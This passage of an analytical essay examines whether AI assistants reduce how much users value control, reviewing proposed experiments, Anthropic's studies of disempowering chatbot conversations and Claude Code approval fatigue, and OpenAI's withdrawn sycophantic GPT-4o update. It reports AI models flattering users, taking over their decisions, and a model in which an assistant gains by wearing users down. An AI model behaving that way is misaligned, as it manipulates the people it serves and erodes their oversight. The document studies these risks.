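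The experiments suggest that most people value control, that some consistently value it more than others, and that how much they value it depends on the decision and on who would take over. They don't show that a person comes to value control less, or more, because someone has repeatedly acted without asking her. Most of the differences between settings come from comparing different people, and even someone who does react differently in a new setting may react as before when she returns to the old one.

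### Measuring control value before and after

None of these experiments measured how much the same people valued control before and after using an assistant for some time. The two-part method could be adapted to do this.

1. Before anyone uses an assistant, researchers price each participant's control value. The project could be a real purchase, with an AI agent whose chance of choosing well is known.
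2. They give participants a monthly budget and randomly assign them to an assistant that asks before each purchase, an assistant that buys without asking, or no assistant.
3. After three months, they repeat the pricing with new gambles and an unfamiliar agent.
4. They take the assistants away and price control once more several months later.

The two-part method suits this purpose because trust and habit would affect it less than they affect everyday behaviour. Participants state how reliable an agent would have to be before they would hand over the decision, so their answers don't depend on how reliable they believe any particular agent is. Having to state this minimum also makes it harder for them to let things through merely because they have lost the habit of checking.

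The group without an assistant would show how much people's answers change with time and practice at the task. The two assistants would still differ in how good their purchases were, because people who are asked first can block bad ones. A change in how much people value control might then be a reaction to wasted money. Researchers could reduce this problem by having both assistants make the same purchases, chosen so that participants would almost always approve them.

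If being bypassed makes people care less about control, participants whose assistant never asked them should put a lower price on control than those whose assistant asked or those who had no assistant. A recovery after the assistants are gone would suggest that people had only adjusted to their situation, while a lasting drop would be more worrying. A higher price would mean the worked model predicted the wrong direction. An equal drop in both groups with assistants would suggest that the convenience of having an assistant caused it, not bypassing.

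Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. In Zurich, the standard deviation between principals was 15.6 percentage points. If the spread were the same and researchers compared only the final prices, they would need about 55 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving from 16.7 percent, and about 425 in each group to detect a fall of three points. Using each participant's starting price as a baseline would reduce these numbers if people's answers are reasonably stable over time, which the experiment would also measure.

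The average could also hide opposite reactions, with some people coming to value control less and others more. Individual prices are too noisy to show this reliably, since an alpha of 0.62 means that nearly two fifths of the variation between people's scores is measurement error. Researchers could instead compare groups they defined in advance, such as people who initially placed a high or low value on control.

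Experiments could also vary how often the assistant acts without asking, from a few purchases to nearly all of them. This would give an estimate of how much each purchase made without asking changes the value people place on control. The worked model uses an assumed number for this.

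## Records of deployed assistants

Companies that run AI assistants already have records of millions of people choosing how much to decide for themselves. These records can show that users reward an assistant for making decisions for them, or that they check its work less than they used to. Both can happen without any fall in control value, k, which the records don't measure directly. The advantage of these records over simulations and laboratory experiments is that the users, tasks and ratings are real.

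### Handing decisions to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for *situational disempowerment*, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm rather than the harm itself.

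To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. In a check on 50 conversations, its ratings matched a person's exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time, though within one level is a forgiving standard on a four-level scale. In a separate check, the small model had discarded about 12 percent of the conversations the larger one would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind.

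The next table combines the study's counts with two rates of severe cases from secondary accounts. The rate for actions comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the rate for value judgements comes from the summary *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*. The last column shows how many conversations Sharma and colleagues grouped to look for common patterns.

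| Potential for distorted | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases | Moderate or severe conversations grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | the assistant confirms a delusion or makes facts up | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 |
| Value judgements | the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 |
| Actions | the user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 |

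Handing over actions was the least common pattern among severe cases but the most common when moderate cases were included. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

In the action cases, users typically asked what to do or say, accepted a complete script and came back for the next one. Some asked the assistant to think for them. Delegation stayed steady in most of these conversations but escalated in a substantial number. This is slight evidence against rapid erosion, but each transcript covers only one conversation, so nobody can tell whether a user who asks for a script today used to write her own messages.

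The study's definition of disempowerment also differs from a fall in control value. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. If a travel customer has been worn down to k = 0 but her assistant books flights that suit her, she still has accurate beliefs and gets what she values. Their scale also rates help with low-stakes tasks as "none", so it would probably miss her case.

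In 0.018 percent of the conversations studied, users had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. They had typically sent a message the assistant drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that they still cared about speaking for themselves. But looking for regret is a poor way to find people who have stopped caring about control, because they wouldn't regret losing it.

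To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rise also occurred within those topics. But users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the people who give ratings may have changed, in which case the trend in recorded behaviour may not reflect a change in how any particular person behaves.

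### Do people reward it?

In the same ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions each had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having actually acted against their values, probably because many of them were expressing regret.

Developers who train an assistant on such ratings may be rewarding it for taking over decisions. This is the closest these records come to showing the incentive, but it is only a correlation. Sharma and colleagues point out that each rating covers a whole conversation and that they don't know how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who ask a chatbot to make their romantic decisions may give higher ratings in general. The pattern also includes false beliefs, where users don't hand over a decision. In all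 three cases, users may have been rewarding agreement and confidence rather than the handover of decisions.

The researchers then ran a three-step test of a standard *preference model*, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the score used in training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

1. Claude wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one.
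2. For each of the 360, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies, and another model judged whether each reply supported disempowerment.
3. The researchers drew some number N of the replies, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and checked whether disempowering replies became more or less common as N grew.

The frequency of disempowering replies changed little. The preference model didn't favor them the way users who gave thumbs up seemed to, but it didn't reliably score them lower either. The judge was noisy and sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

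One of the invented conversations comes close to the choice between asking a user and bypassing her judgment. A user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten, can't think straight and begs the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells her to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but says she knows her situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model gave the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. In three similar examples, about a toddler's tantrum, a child's homework and a roommate's unpaid bills, the more directive reply also scored 0.4 to 0.7 higher. Sharma and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the preference, so they aren't typical of all 360.

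The user with the report has told the assistant that answering questions is too much for her right now. In the travel model, this means her asking cost, q, is high, and the directive reply may serve her well whatever her control value is. The preference model also scores one reply at a time. A training method that uses these single-reply scores can favour replies that take over, but it does not reward making her easier to satisfy next month.

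Sharma and colleagues offer two readings of their results. Short-term approval may be a poor target for training, because it rewards replies that people would reject on reflection. Or people may have a robust wish to defer, in which case the ratings reflect what they want. The low ratings from users who expressed regret favour the first reading in those cases. The second gets some support from how often users asked outright to be told what to do, and Scanlon's point that choice can be a burden helps explain such requests. Both readings can apply to the same person, who may be happy to delegate a shopping list but regret delegating a breakup message. Asking users a month later whether they would hand over the same decision again would help to separate the two readings, although someone who had come to value control less in the meantime might say yes for that reason.

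### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training included ratings from users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. It reported that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

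The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

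The new model mostly did well in tests before release. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now calls wrong. User approval was thus misleading both in training and in the decision to release. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback also passed standard tests while behaving badly.

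This episode shows a reward for pleasing people, which differs from a reward for reducing their control. An assistant that endorses every plan still leaves the decisions to the user, though it provides no check on bad ones. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days, too soon to learn whether it had changed what people wanted.

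OpenAI's proposed remedy could affect control value more than the update did. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should discourage flattery that users come to resent, but in the travel model, wearing the customer down is worthwhile because later trips count. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target only if the assistant hasn't changed the people who give the later ratings. OpenAI also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, which would help if they kept using that control.

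### Approvals and interruptions in coding agents

Records of coding agents come closer to the travel example, because these programs take actions and can ask first. Claude Code's original default was to ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newcomers turn these requests off entirely in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share passes 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt the agent in 5 percent of its turns, while more experienced users do so in about 9 percent.

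Part of this change may come from which users kept using the agent. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked letting the agent run may have used it less or stopped using it.

Trust is a plausible explanation for the users who stayed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic adds that some users may only have been changing a default that never suited them, in which case their behaviour changed but their trust and how much they valued control did not.

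Most interruptions seem to be about results. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 percent). In 7 percent, they wanted to take the next step themselves, which is the reason closest to control value. A programmer with k = 0 would still interrupt to prevent a mistake, so a rising interruption rate doesn't prove that k hasn't fallen.

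Newer figures show that how much people check depends heavily on what the agent asks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 percent of whole plans presented for approval. People who had become indifferent to having a say would be unlikely to reject so many plans. However, they may be rejecting bad plans purely for the sake of the result, which would again leave k unknown.

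Inattention may explain a good deal of the 97 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But a decline within a single session looks like tiredness or habit, and there is no reason to think the testers came to value control less in that time.

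Fatigue matters for the incentive all the same, because it lowers v, the information value of asking. An automatic check lowers it further. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that it missed. With the check in place, asking the testers as well would have stopped a further 0.6 percent of the dangerous commands. For safety purposes, v is then close to zero, and almost any asking cost exceeds it, which is when an assistant can gain from a fall in control value. (For plans, where users often disagree with the agent, v is evidently much higher.)

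On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users can still choose manual approval. It compared the two systems on dangerous commands, resistance to attacks and the amount of finished work, and the automatic check did at least as well as people on every safety measure. These results support the change, but the comparison didn't measure whether users mind losing the approval requests. Since the switch, a fall in manual approvals is even weaker evidence of users' attitudes, because most people keep a default. Large organisations kept manual approval as their default for longer, so a survey of both groups before and after the switch could have tested for a change in control value, if it allowed for other differences between the groups.

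### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how users and the AI agent divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do, but only 20 percent of those on how to do it. This fits the difference between plans and single commands. People keep the decisions in which their own aims matter most, as the travel customer would if she chose the destination and let her assistant choose the seat.

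The same study found that experts delegate more. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. So a user who leaves more to the agent may be giving it better instructions rather than becoming passive. However, the result partly follows from how the study measured expertise, because the model rated users on how precisely they directed the agent and whether they corrected it.

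People also lead most ordinary conversations with chatbots. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rated 244,959 conversations on a scale of human involvement and found that the person led with the AI's help in 72 percent. The AI acted alone or with minimal human input in 18 percent, mostly when producing documents. This is evidence that most users have not handed over control. But the study covers a single period, so it can't show a trend, and people may lead because they have to explain what they want, not because they enjoy it.

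Enthusiasts for more independent agents seem more willing to give up control. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Users kept giving it access to more things, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Only about 3 percent of the posts concerned approval steps or other points where a user can intervene.

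About two thirds of the posts on human oversight described it as working, and people write less about things that work, so the small number of these posts needn't mean that people were indifferent to control. Posts that mentioned the effort of supervising the agent mostly described some value as unmet, which suggests that supervising it was a real burden. People who give an experimental agent a debit card may also have valued control unusually little to begin with. Ma and colleagues counted posts and didn't follow the people who wrote them, so the study can't show whether anyone's attitude changed.

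Handing over tasks can even feel like gaining control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a Google-led ethnographic study, argues that researchers need to examine both how much agency people feel they have and its real effects. It also notes that the cumulative effects of long-term conversational AI use outside controlled settings remain unclear. The travel customer might truthfully say that she has never felt more in charge of her time, while caring less each month about who picks her flights.

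### What opinion polls add

In 2026 polls, most US adults said that AI was developing too fast. If AI assistants were making people in general indifferent to control, the public might have grown relaxed about AI instead.

These polls are evidence against a general loss of concern about AI, but they are a weak measure of control value. A person can want AI companies to slow down because she fears for her job or her children's safety, and still be happy for an assistant to buy her plane tickets without being asked. Someone who welcomes rapid progress may also insist on approving every purchase. The samples include people who seldom or never use an assistant, so assistants have had little or no chance to change their attitudes. Even a large fall in k among heavy users could therefore not show up in a national average.

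A poll could get closer by asking the question that defines k: how much would people mind if an assistant bought exactly the ticket they would have chosen, without checking first? Pollsters would need to ask the same people every year and record how much they use assistants. The answers would still be weaker evidence than the prices people put on control in the laboratory, because respondents lose nothing by answering a poll inaccurately.
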